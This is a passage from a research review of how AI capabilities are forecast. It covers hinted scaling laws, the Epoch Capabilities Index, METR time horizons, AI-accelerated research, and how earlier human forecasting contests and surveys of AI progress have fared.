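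In the most extreme case, the researchers forecast from only the two smallest Qwen2.5 models. The ordinary curve predicted that the largest model would score nearly 100% on AIME, but it scored 12%. The hinted forecast was off by 3 points. The median gap looks large partly because the ordinary method does so poorly in such cases, where it has only near-zero scores.

Averaging the two kinds of hint also hid some large errors. For Delphi models more than ten times beyond the fitted range, predictions were too low with masking alone and too high with truncation alone. The average did well because these errors partly cancelled, which may not happen on another test.

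### Why some hints work and others do not

A hint that makes a test easier can improve forecasts only if it helps more capable models more than less capable ones, at least over some range. Van Adrichem and colleagues considered a hint that gives the correct answer with probability H and otherwise does nothing. At H = 0.5, every model that scores zero on the original test scores 50%. The hint raises the scores without revealing any difference between the models, and the researchers prove that it cannot improve any forecast.

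Logit mixing sometimes ranked models in the wrong order. On AIME, small Qwen2.5 models scored higher than larger ones at some hint levels. The small models' next-token predictions were less confident, so the teacher's choice prevailed more often. At H = 1, when the two disagreed, the teacher's choice prevailed 51% of the time for the smallest model and 37% for one with 7 billion parameters. Rescaling the teacher's logits mostly fixed the ranking and reduced the forecast error from 6.4 to 4.8 points, but the researchers chose that correction after seeing the problem.

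They also tried the older methods on the same models. Treating repeated attempts as a kind of hint usually improved on the ordinary curve, but did worse than truncation and masking together. A two-step law using the loss on the worked solutions predicted a score near zero for the largest Delphi model. It could extrapolate the loss, but its conversion from loss to accuracy had to be fitted to scores that were all near zero. Bhagia and colleagues avoided this problem because their small models already scored above chance. Adding eleven stronger models from other developers fixed the conversion for Delphi, but small errors in the predicted loss then caused large errors in the predicted score. A company training the most capable model so far would have no stronger models to add.

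Hints have a similar weakness because they require a correct solution to each problem. GSM8K comes with worked solutions, but the researchers had to generate solutions for AIME and Humanity's Last Exam with much stronger models, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5. They used only 176 of the exam's 2,500 questions, partly because of this requirement. Hints would be unavailable for problems that no person or model has solved. Van Adrichem and colleagues suggest giving agents hints by replaying part of a successful attempt and letting the model finish, but they tested neither this approach nor dangerous abilities.

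The largest models already existed when the researchers made these forecasts, and they had chosen their formula after seeing how scores varied across the full range of sizes. OpenAI's registered predictions and the later test by Ruan and colleagues were stricter in this respect. Delphi is also the only model family in the study designed to vary only in scale. The GSM8K result is impressive, but it covers only one ability in that family.

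### The need for a test and a similar way of training

Some of these methods have successfully predicted much further ahead than others. The table compares the training computation of the target model with that of the largest model used to predict it. It leaves out Ruan and colleagues, who predicted from test scores instead of computation.

| Source | What differed among the small models | Computation of the target relative to the largest model in the fit |
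|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Pass rate over many attempts | At least 1,000 times |
| Hu and colleagues | Pass rate over up to 100,000 attempts | About 2.6 times |
| Bhagia and colleagues | Loss on correct answers | About 80 and 200 times |
| Snell and colleagues | Scores after fine-tuning | About 2 to 4 times |
| van Adrichem and colleagues | Scores with hints | 1,000 times, on GSM8K |

In all the long-range successes, researchers predicted a model's performance from smaller models trained in much the same way. The methods require this similarity, since a change in training data alone can alter the relation between loss and ability. The approach of Ruan and colleagues tolerates more differences between model families, but it still requires a new model to show the same relation between standard tests and the target task as earlier models did. None of these forecasts accounts for a new training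 method that improves one ability much more than the rest.

Every method also needs an existing test with a way to recognise a correct answer. Fine-tuning needs training examples as well, and hints need either worked solutions or a capable teacher.

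## Whether fitted trends hold at larger scales and under new training methods

Most forecasts in the previous section covered a few tests and similarly trained models. A harder check is to count how many tests in a large, ordinary batch have scores that follow a regular curve at all. Another is to extend a trend from earlier models and see whether later models trained by newer methods still fall on it.

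### How often test scores follow a regular curve

In 2024 Gadre and colleagues trained models on several collections of text and reported that test scores followed a simple function of loss:

y = a × e^(c·x) + b

Here y is the score, x is the loss on text kept out of training, and a, b and c are fitted constants. If a task obeys this formula, its scores lie on a straight line when plotted against e^(c·x), and a forecaster can extend the line to a larger model. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined the same results and sorted all 46 tasks by the shape of their curves. Only 18 tasks, or 39%, lay close to a straight line. The paper's main text gives no numerical cut-off for "close", so the share might be somewhat different under a stricter or looser standard.

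The other 28 tasks departed from the line in five ways:

- Inverse: scores fell as the models improved at predicting text.
- Nonmonotonic: scores changed direction along the way.
- Noisy: scores improved, but with a lot of scatter.
- Trendless: scores had no visible relation to loss.
- Breakthrough: scores stayed flat and then rose steeply.

Some of these are bigger problems for forecasting than others. Hinted scaling laws are meant for breakthrough tasks, and a trendless task may only need a wider range of models. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, a second group of models showed no trend because their losses were too similar, while Gadre and colleagues found a trend with models that covered a wider range. CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, is more troubling. Its scores changed direction in one group of models and followed a clean curve in the other, although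 the two studies used several of the same training collections. The studies differed in details such as the number of answer options.

The choice of text for measuring loss can also change the conclusion. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, models trained on the RedPajama dataset did better at a given loss than models trained on the C4 dataset when researchers measured loss on C4. When they measured it on computer code, the C4 models did better.

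Lourie and colleagues call these scaling laws unreliable under current practice but allow that better techniques may help. The share of tasks they found to scale regularly is not far from the success rate of Bhagia and colleagues, who forecast four of eight tests to within two percentage points, though the two studies used different criteria. A forecaster should at least check that a task has scaled regularly before extending its curve, and should not assume that the pattern will hold in models trained and tested differently.

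### How much tuning a scaling law needs

Some irregularity comes from poorly tuned small models. Before training, developers choose settings called hyperparameters, such as the learning rate (how far each adjustment moves the parameters). A bad choice leaves a model with a higher loss than it could have reached at that size. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie and colleagues fitted scaling laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters, trying different numbers of hyperparameter settings at each size. They then tested the laws on models with up to 268 million parameters.

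No scaling law was visible with 4 combinations of settings per model size, and with 16 the results were too noisy to fit. A law appeared with 64 combinations but extrapolated poorly to larger models. It became accurate only with 256.

Small models need so many tries because good settings are rarer for them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of random combinations of settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Trying four combinations therefore gives a 28% chance of finding at least one that good for the smaller model and a 73% chance for the larger one. With too few tries, small models look worse than they should, which can distort or hide the curve. Trying hundreds of combinations is practical at this scale, since one training run with a billion parameters takes as much compute as 65,536 runs with 4 million.

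Even with careful tuning, a scaling law cannot be safely extended indefinitely. Lourie and colleagues fitted the law several times to independent samples of 128 runs. The fitted curves agreed near the data but diverged beyond it, because each gave a different estimate of the floor, E. They ran into this problem when comparing two ways of arranging a transformer's layers. One did better at every size they explored, but their prediction of whether the other would eventually overtake it depended on whether they assumed both had the same floor.

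The discussion so far concerns loss, which scaling laws predict best. A loss forecast applies to abilities only while the training data stay the same.

### Limits fitted to earlier models

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, tested whether a trend holds when training methods change. To learn how high a model can score after post-training, they estimated the score on each benchmark that 98% of models with a given amount of pretraining computation do not exceed. They fitted an S-shaped curve to this limit using thousands of models from a public leaderboard, then checked it against models from the following three months.

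On four of the six tests, the share of newer models at or below the limit stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98%. These four included MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU) and GPQA (difficult science questions). Newer models exceeded the limit too often on competition mathematics and, to a lesser extent, on a test of following instructions.

Two points is a lenient standard, because a limit set far too high would cover every model and still be off by only two points. However, Zhang and colleagues also used a second measure that penalises such limits, and it was stable on the same four tests. They checked only models within the range of computation they had already seen, so they tested whether the limits hold over time, not whether they hold at larger scales. Taking computation into account also helped less than one might expect. A rule that gave every model the same limit had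 an average error of 3.6 points, compared with 2.2 for the fitted curve.

A check over a longer period is more convincing. The researchers evaluated another 2,400 models, released between April 2024 and March 2026, that had never been on the leaderboard. The old limits held for these too, again with mathematics as the main exception.

Post-training contributes much more to mathematics and instruction-following than to MMLU-Pro, where models that have had only pretraining already score close to the estimated limit. In the other two areas, such models score far below it. Zhang and colleagues estimate that, between the earliest and latest models in their data, the limit for a model with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% to 94% on the mathematics test and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro. Some of both increases may reflect more computation, since developers can train a model of the same size on more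 text. A trend based on pretraining computation seems to hold best where pretraining supplies most of the ability. If a new training method broke the trend, forecasters would find out only after a run of models had scored above the limit.

### Two measures of progress over time

Developers constantly change their methods, so many forecasters track the performance of the best available models over calendar time instead of fitting curves that relate performance to computation. They rely heavily on two measures.

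The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, comes from the research group Epoch AI and combines nearly 40 tests into one number. It uses a statistical method similar to those behind school examinations. In models of this type, the expected score on a test is

score = σ(s × (C − D))

where C is the capability of the model, D is the difficulty of the test, s is how sharply the test separates weak models from strong ones, and σ is the same sigmoid curve as in the hinted scaling law. Researchers estimate all the values together from a large table of scores. A model gets a high C by doing well on tests that other capable models find hard. Two models need not have taken the same tests, and when models max out an old test, harder ones take over.

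The index's units are arbitrary. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and there is no maximum. A slope of 14 points a year is not meaningful by itself, but a change from 7 to 14 would mean that progress on the index had doubled in speed. A single number also leaves out a lot of information. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) found that a general factor extracted from many test scores can act as a proxy for model size.

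The other measure is the time horizon, which comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR pays people to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then has a model attempt the same tasks and fits a curve to the model's success rate against the human time. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. A horizon of two hours means that the model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours, however long the model itself takes.

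METR originally found that the horizon doubled about every seven months. For models released in 2024 and 2025, the doubling time was closer to three and a half months, roughly a tenfold increase each year. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a 50% horizon (the task length at which it succeeds half the time) of about 12 hours, but its 80% horizon was only about 70 minutes.

Estimates this long depend on few tasks. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, the suite had 170 tasks, of which 66 take a person under a minute and only seven take at least eight hours. Nearly all the others take less than five hours. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* argues that the slope matters, and that it hardly matters whether a model's true horizon is 12 or 16 hours. That is fair for a trend over several years, but the most recent part of the slope depends on the least certain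 estimates. METR has written that abilities relevant to AI research are "getting harder to measure".

### Reasoning models and the first change of slope

Both measures have changed slope, as have two related ones.

| Measure | Change | Approximate date |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on the ECI | From about 8 to about 15 points a year | April 2024 |
| METR's time horizon | Growth became 40% faster | October 2024 |
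| Anthropic's models on the company's own version of the ECI | Growth became 1.9 times as fast | October 2025 |
| Loss of OpenAI's base models on its own code | From a fall of 0.022 a year to 0.156 | Early 2026 |

Epoch AI found the first two changes and notes that they roughly coincide with the rise of reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. It warns that index values from before 2023 are highly uncertain, so the earlier slope is also highly uncertain. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI fitted several kinds of curve to four measures of progress and compared how well each curve predicted data left out of the fitting. Three of the four measures gave strong evidence of acceleration.

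Extending the trend for non-reasoning models from September 2024 to June 2026 would have given a forecast nearly 20 points too low on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The best such model scored about 133 in September 2024, and these models have gained about 6 points a year, which projects to about 143. Epoch AI puts the best score in June 2026 at 162.5, for Claude Fable 5. The shortfall equals about 17 months of progress at the newer rate of 14 points a year.

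Scaling laws for loss gave no hint of this, because the improvement came after pretraining. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, compared the pretraining losses of several OpenAI models with their scores on AECI, Anthropic's version of the index:

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 (reasoning) | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 (reasoning) | About 0.902 | 149 |
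| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

Among the models without reasoning, GPT-4.5 had a lower loss and a higher score than GPT-4o, as a scaling law would suggest. But o1 scored 15.5 points above GPT-4o at the same loss, and o3 scored higher than GPT-4.5 despite a higher loss. Kaplan similarly found that three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. The rule that equal loss means equal ability describes models straight after pretraining, which very few people use.

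Training computation also became a poorer predictor of ability. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI used less computation to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5 because it focused on post-training, yet GPT-5 scored about 12 points higher on the ECI. Kaplan writes that better algorithms have accounted for most of the recent growth in abilities, and that most Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations in training. He adds that outside estimates of their computation have usually been too high. Even with a perfect scaling law, an outsider could therefore make wrong predictions by using the wrong amount of computation, and the law would not predict how fast algorithms improve.

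After the change in 2024, the ECI followed a new straight line for almost two years. A line that starts from o1-mini, one of the first reasoning models, and climbs 14 points a year reaches 161 in June 2026, close to the actual 162.5. Close agreement was expected, because Epoch AI had fitted the slope to those same models. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was a fairer test. The line reaches about 167 on its release date, but Epoch AI's newsletter *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026 gave the model a score of 174, which put it roughly half a year ahead of the line.

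### AI help with research

The newer acceleration may have a different cause. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR spent eleven weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewed about fifteen of its staff. Growth in training computation did not explain the change. METR tentatively guesses that AI help with research accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up, although other causes probably mattered more in late 2025.

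METR's central estimate is that AECI scores now rise 1.9 times as fast as before, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggests that either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot assess it.

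Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the publicly released models alone fit a single step up at Claude Mythos Preview, with the same slope before and after. Adding Anthropic's unreleased models makes that explanation hard to defend and raises the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. A step and a steeper slope predict similar scores for a few months but very different scores after a year.

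Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much help from AI a doubled pace would require. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. The argument has three steps:

1. Abilities grow through more training computation and through better methods. If computation grows as before, methods must improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the overall pace. (This follows if methods normally supply between half and two-thirds of the growth.) To allow for uncertainty, Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3.
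2. Finding better methods takes both labour and computation for experiments. If the two matter equally, the rate of discovery rises with the square root of labour. Doubling or tripling that rate then takes four to nine times the labour.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes still more labour, perhaps ten times the original amount.

Cotra calls the result very uncertain, and the second step depends heavily on the assumption that labour and experiments matter equally. Still, the argument raises a problem for extrapolating trends over time. If AI systems speed up the research that produces their successors, the slope of the trend line depends on the abilities it is supposed to predict. The line may then curve upwards, or flatten if experiments become the bottleneck, and past scores alone are weak evidence for which will happen.

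It can be hard to tell in time whether a model has crossed an early-warning threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low catastrophic risk, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed its early-warning threshold for automated research.

### A jump in one ability

A general index can rise steadily while one ability improves faster. In April 2026, Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview because of its skill at hacking. Two months later, Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* and found a real jump in the ability to turn known software flaws into working attacks. The model was about seven months ahead of the trend. It was unclear whether the model was much better in practice at finding new flaws.

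Mythos Preview was also unusually strong in general. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* estimates from Anthropic's index that the company made at least half a year's normal progress in two months, so the jump in exploiting flaws was partly due to broader improvement. Extending the earlier trend would have predicted the same skill by about November 2026, and an error of seven months is modest for this subject. But for a software company planning its repairs, those seven months could matter more than the trend's accuracy over several years.

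### What the trends can predict

These trends are the best evidence that performance will improve. Some of that support is automatic, since a record of the best score so far can never fall. But the records kept rising through large changes in method, and the main changes in slope were all increases.

The trends are less useful for predicting when, or at what scale, a model will reach a given level. Over short periods with stable methods, forecasts have been off by months. A forecast of the ECI that spanned the arrival of reasoning models would have been off by well over a year. Forecasts based on scale are also harder because the same amount of computation now produces much more ability than it did. Forecast ranges should therefore be wider than those calculated only from the scatter around the fitted line, to allow for another change of method.

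How sudden progress appears depends on how many tasks are averaged together. The ECI has mostly followed a straight line with occasional bends, but more than half of the individual tasks that Lourie, Hu and Cho examined followed no regular line. A smooth trend in the index, like one in loss, is therefore poor evidence that a particular ability will arrive smoothly.

None of these trends can predict a new kind of ability. The ECI covers only existing tests, and METR measures time horizons only on tasks it has already chosen. A model could learn to do something outside those tests and tasks while both curves continued exactly as forecast.

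## How well people have forecast test scores and the pace of progress

A fitted curve leaves out much that a person might consider, such as a promising new training method or a company's change of priorities. Since 2019, several contests and surveys have recorded people's predictions about AI, with dates and numbers, and many of those dates have now passed.

### How to score a probability forecast

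Careful forecasters give a range of outcomes with probabilities instead of a single number. Suppose someone predicts the best score on a test next June, with a 5% chance that it will be below 30%, a 50% chance below 45% and a 95% chance below 70%. These three scores are the forecast's 5th percentile, median and 95th percentile. If the best score turns out to be 52%, and the forecaster had given a 70% chance of a score below that, the outcome is at the forecast's 70th percentile.

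One outcome at the 97th percentile of a forecast could be bad luck. Over many questions, outcomes should spread evenly across a well-calibrated forecaster's percentiles, with about a tenth below the 10th percentile, half below the median, and so on. If most outcomes land above the median, the forecasts are too low, and if too many land near either end, the ranges are too narrow.

A forecaster who always gives very wide ranges can be calibrated and still be of little use. Contests therefore also reward people for putting a high probability on what happens. On a yes-or-no question, the logarithmic score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome, so lower is better. (Some websites reverse the sign.) A language model's loss on a token is calculated the same way. Forecasters get the best score on average by stating the probability they believe.

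### The first contests

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, set up a contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate forecasts. Forecasters predicted the best score any AI system would reach on each of four tests by 30 June of each of the next four years. One test was MATH, a set of competition math problems that Steinhardt's group had published. At least one person had told the group that the test was pointless because it was so far beyond what models could do.

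When the forecasts were made, the best score on MATH was 6.9%. Forecasters predicted 12.7% for June 2022, but the actual score was 50.3%. On the multiple-choice test MMLU, they predicted 57.1% and the score was about 68%. Both results were far into the upper tail of the forecasters' distribution. Progress on recognising actions in videos was also somewhat faster than they predicted. Only robustness, measured by whether a system can still recognise pictures that someone has altered to mislead it, improved more slowly than forecast.

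Forecasters predicted that models would score just over 50% on MATH by 2025. The forecast surprised Steinhardt, who thought it implied too fast a pace, but models reached that score three years early.

Google published the MATH result, from its model Minerva, on the day the forecasts came due. The best score a day earlier was about 7%, so the same forecast would have looked slightly too optimistic. Hypermind also limited how wide a range people could enter, which may explain part of the miss on MMLU but does not explain the miss on MATH. Steinhardt had separately paid Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record, to predict the 2026 MATH score using software without that limit, and Minerva's 2022 score was at about the 75th percentile of their forecast.

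In July 2022, Steinhardt registered his own forecasts of AI scores on the MATH and MMLU benchmarks for June 2023. The actual MATH score, 69.6%, was at the 41st percentile of his forecast, and the actual MMLU score was at the 66th. The combined forecast on Metaculus, a website that pools many people's predictions, did about as well. Hypermind's forecasters predicted far too low a score on MMLU for a second year.

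Steinhardt had also published his reasons, so readers could check them. He had listed several likely sources of improvement on MATH and expected only some of them to work out. Most did, but he had forgotten that the next models would be trained on more data as well as being larger. Two outcomes are too few to show that anyone is well calibrated, and Steinhardt made these forecasts after Minerva had shown what was possible.

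Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, reviewed forecasts on questions that Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, had commissioned from Metaculus in 2019. Of the 111 questions, 69 had clear outcomes by June 2023. Overall, the outcomes were spread evenly across the forecasts' percentiles, so the forecasts looked unbiased. But when Prieto sorted the questions by subject, the results showed that forecasters had underestimated test scores and overestimated the growth of computing power and the number of research papers.

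Prieto doubts that these indicators can show that models do better on tests than in the real world, because some of them have little to do with AI. For instance, the computing questions included the total power of the world's top supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations.

The forecasts were not very accurate. About 30% did worse than a forecast that gave equal probability to every possible answer. When forecasters were too optimistic about progress, the outcome fell below their 10th percentile more often than between their 10th and 50th. If they had been well calibrated, it would have fallen between the 10th and 50th four times as often as below the 10th.

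### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve forecasts, brought together 169 people to predict threats to humanity. Some were experts in a relevant field. Others were superforecasters, generalists with an excellent record on other questions. The participants tried to persuade one another before giving their final answers. The institute's accuracy report, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, covers the 38 questions that had outcomes by mid-2025. Its summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what happened in AI:

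| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both the experts and the superforecasters expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off on every question. In the first round, the superforecasters' 95th percentile for the MATH score in 2024 was only 55%. Minerva reached 50% at about the time those answers were due, which may have given the experts an advantage because they were more likely to have heard of it.

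The same people were too optimistic about clean energy, so excessive caution about technology in general cannot explain these errors. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50.

Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but individual participants did no better than two mechanical rules: assuming nothing would change and extending the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute points out that many questions concerned rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, which favours such rules. The result is therefore only weak evidence that extending a trend would have worked for AI.

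### The 2025 survey

At the end of 2024, the website AI Digest invited its readers to predict AI progress over the following year. According to Epoch AI, which analysed the results, 421 people took part. Most had some professional or academic experience of AI, usually no more than five years. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030, so the group expected unusually fast progress.

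| Question | Value at the time of the survey | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks; 1 = strong human solution) | 0.60, then 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 55%, then 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
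| Cybench (cybersecurity competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

(OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open. Where the table gives two starting values, the second is the best score known after that announcement. It was o3's own score on FrontierMath and SWE-bench Verified, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's on RE-Bench. Annualised revenue is one month's revenue multiplied by twelve.)

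The forecasts for FrontierMath and RE-Bench were almost exactly right. The RE-Bench result is less certain than it looks, because it comes from one model on five of the seven tasks, and another model might have scored higher. Some individual forecasts for RE-Bench were above 1.82, roughly the highest average score the tasks allow.

Among the tests, respondents' forecasts were least accurate for Cybench. Epoch AI concludes from the reasons they gave that many did not extend the existing trend. Others expected companies to avoid reporting high scores that might suggest dangerous hacking ability. On SWE-bench Verified, respondents expected the score to climb almost to its ceiling, but it did not get that high. Epoch AI considers their reasoning sound and is not sure why the score did not go higher.

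Respondents also gave probabilities that OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median was 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for acting autonomously and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three ratings. By the logarithmic score, where lower is better, these medians average 0.72, slightly worse than the 0.69 for answering 50% every time. Three questions are too few to judge the forecasts by, but many respondents were wrong about weapons because they did not expect a model to give useful help to people with only basic training, which was one of two routes to a higher rating. They were right, as far as Epoch AI knows, that a model would struggle to invent a new kind of threat, which was the other route.

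People's accuracy in forecasting test scores had little relation to their views about the more distant future. Those who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted the results about as well as those who expected such machines later. In the 2022 tournament, short-term accuracy also had almost no correlation with how large a risk people saw by 2100.

### Grading a whole scenario

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues of the AI Futures Project wrote *AI 2027* (2025), a month-by-month story in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superhuman during 2027. They considered 2027 the single most likely year, but their median dates were somewhat later. The story contained enough numbers for them to check its accuracy later.

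*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), by the AI Futures Project, compares the pace of real events with the pace in the AI 2027 story. A pace of 100% means that events are on schedule, and at 50% they take twice as long as in the story. The report put the overall pace during 2025 at about 65%. At that rate, something that the story placed two years after publication would arrive after about three. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of schedule, at about $20 billion a year instead of the predicted $18 billion. Progress on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified was well behind schedule. AI 2027 predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain.

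The overall figure depends on the averaging method. The AI Futures Project first averaged within categories, such as computing power or revenue, and then across them. Averaging the 15 predictions directly gives 75%, because seven of them concern computing power, which mostly grew as predicted.

By August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) put the pace at 70 to 90%. Part of this increase may come from leaving out predictions whose dates had long passed, including those for test scores in mid-2025, such as the slow SWE-bench result. The update also records clear misses. China had not merged its AI projects as it does in the story, and polls showed no rise in public concern about AI.

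### Forecasts for 2026

Some forecasts for the end of 2026 can already be judged, because models have passed or nearly reached the predicted level. Cotra published some of them on 14 January on the blog Planned Obsolescence. Others come from a monthly panel of AI experts and superforecasters, which the Forecasting Research Institute describes in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* and *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The panel figures in the table are the experts' medians.

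| Quantity | Forecaster | Median forecast for the end of 2026 | Level already reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Cotra, January | 169 | 174 in November |
| 50% time horizon | Cotra, January | 24 hours | About 12 hours in February |
| 80% time horizon | Panel, April to May | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours on 8 May |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), difficult programming problems | Panel, November to December 2025 | 14% | 33% soon after the survey closed |

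The index stood at 154 in January, so Cotra expected a gain of 15 points, and it had gained 20 with seven weeks of the year left. Cotra gave up on the time-horizon forecast almost at once. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), Cotra wrote that agents were unlikely to still be failing half of all 24-hour tasks after ten more months of progress, and guessed that the true time horizon would be over 100 hours. This guess may be impossible to check. The estimate of 12 hours already had a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours, and in July Wiblin, an interviewer for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, reported in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) that the best models had reached the top of METR's measuring scale.

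On the programming test, the experts' median forecast for 2030 was also 33%, and a model reached that level within weeks. The error is smaller than it looks in percentages. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's article noted that the set had 15 problems, so 33% means five solved. Earlier models had together already solved three.

AI companies' revenue may again exceed the median forecast. For 2025, Cotra forecast revenue of about $17 billion for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which was close to the survey's median and far below the outcome. For December 2026, Cotra forecast an annualised $110 billion, with a 20% chance of less than $60 billion and a 20% chance of more than $300 billion. Wiblin put Anthropic's revenue alone at $47 billion in May and estimated that Anthropic and OpenAI were on course for more than $200 billion by the end of the year. That would be nearly twice Cotra's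 median forecast but well within Cotra's range.

Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* also reports faster progress than expected. Two models from late 2025 were well above its author's expectations. The author gave this little weight at first, because some models are bound to be larger jumps than others, but the next model exceeded expectations too. If forecasts are unbiased and independent, three outcomes in a row will land above the median forecast one time in eight, so a run like this is a reason to doubt the forecasts.

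### Changing expectations about the pace

The AI Futures Project has repeatedly revised its forecast dates, in both directions. In December 2025, its new mathematical model, *AI Futures Model* (2025), put the full automation of coding three to five years later than its previous model had. A major reason was that the group now expected AI to speed up AI research less before that point. In April 2026, the group moved back towards earlier dates. Kokotajlo's median for an AI that could replace a leading company's software engineers went from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). By August, Kokotajlo's median was November 2027 and Lifland's was January 2030. Lifland also gave a 10% chance that such an AI would take until after 2070.

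METR then estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, which led to a much larger revision. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that AI help alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast. This roughly follows from METR's estimates that the pace is 1.9 times the old one and that AI accounts for 80% of the increase, since 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 is about 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the group had estimated less than a 4% chance of so large an effect by November, even with the most aggressive version of its model.

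Kokotajlo and his coauthors all now think an AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. Kokotajlo previously had the earliest forecast among them, and even he gave only even odds that such an AI would arrive before 2029. The group also gives a 35 to 65% chance that AI will outdo top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

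The revision depends heavily on one uncertain estimate. Lifland and colleagues note that METR would not be surprised by an overall speed-up from 1.3 to 3. At 1.3, the same calculation puts AI's contribution at only 1.24, which would be much less surprising. But in December Lifland's group had lowered its estimate of how much AI helps with research, so it had reason to take the new evidence seriously.

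The Forecasting Research Institute's panel expects much slower progress. In April and May 2026, its experts gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. Assuming this happens, their median forecast was 2050, with a 25% chance of it happening before 2040. The superforecasters' median was 2047. The institute defined artificial general intelligence as a system that outperforms nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

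Different definitions cannot explain a gap of more than 20 years, since beating top experts is a higher standard than beating nine in ten professionals. The panel answered before METR's assessment, which may explain part of the gap. The panel's short-term forecasts have been too low, but this is only weak evidence against its later dates, because someone can expect test scores to rise quickly and still think the tests measure little of what most jobs require.

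### Why the forecasts missed

Some forecasters did not extend an existing trend, as with Cybench. That does not explain the largest miss, on MATH, where the best score stayed at about 7% until the day of Minerva's release. Extending that trend would have given an even lower number than the actual forecast of 12.7%. Cotra's forecast of 169 roughly extended the index's recent growth of 15.5 points a year, and it was too low because growth sped up.

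MATH was too new to have a trend, but the history of other tests might have helped forecasters. On LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage, the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within about a year of the test's publication. Such cases would not have justified a median forecast of 50% for MATH, but they might have led forecasters to give that score more than a tiny probability.

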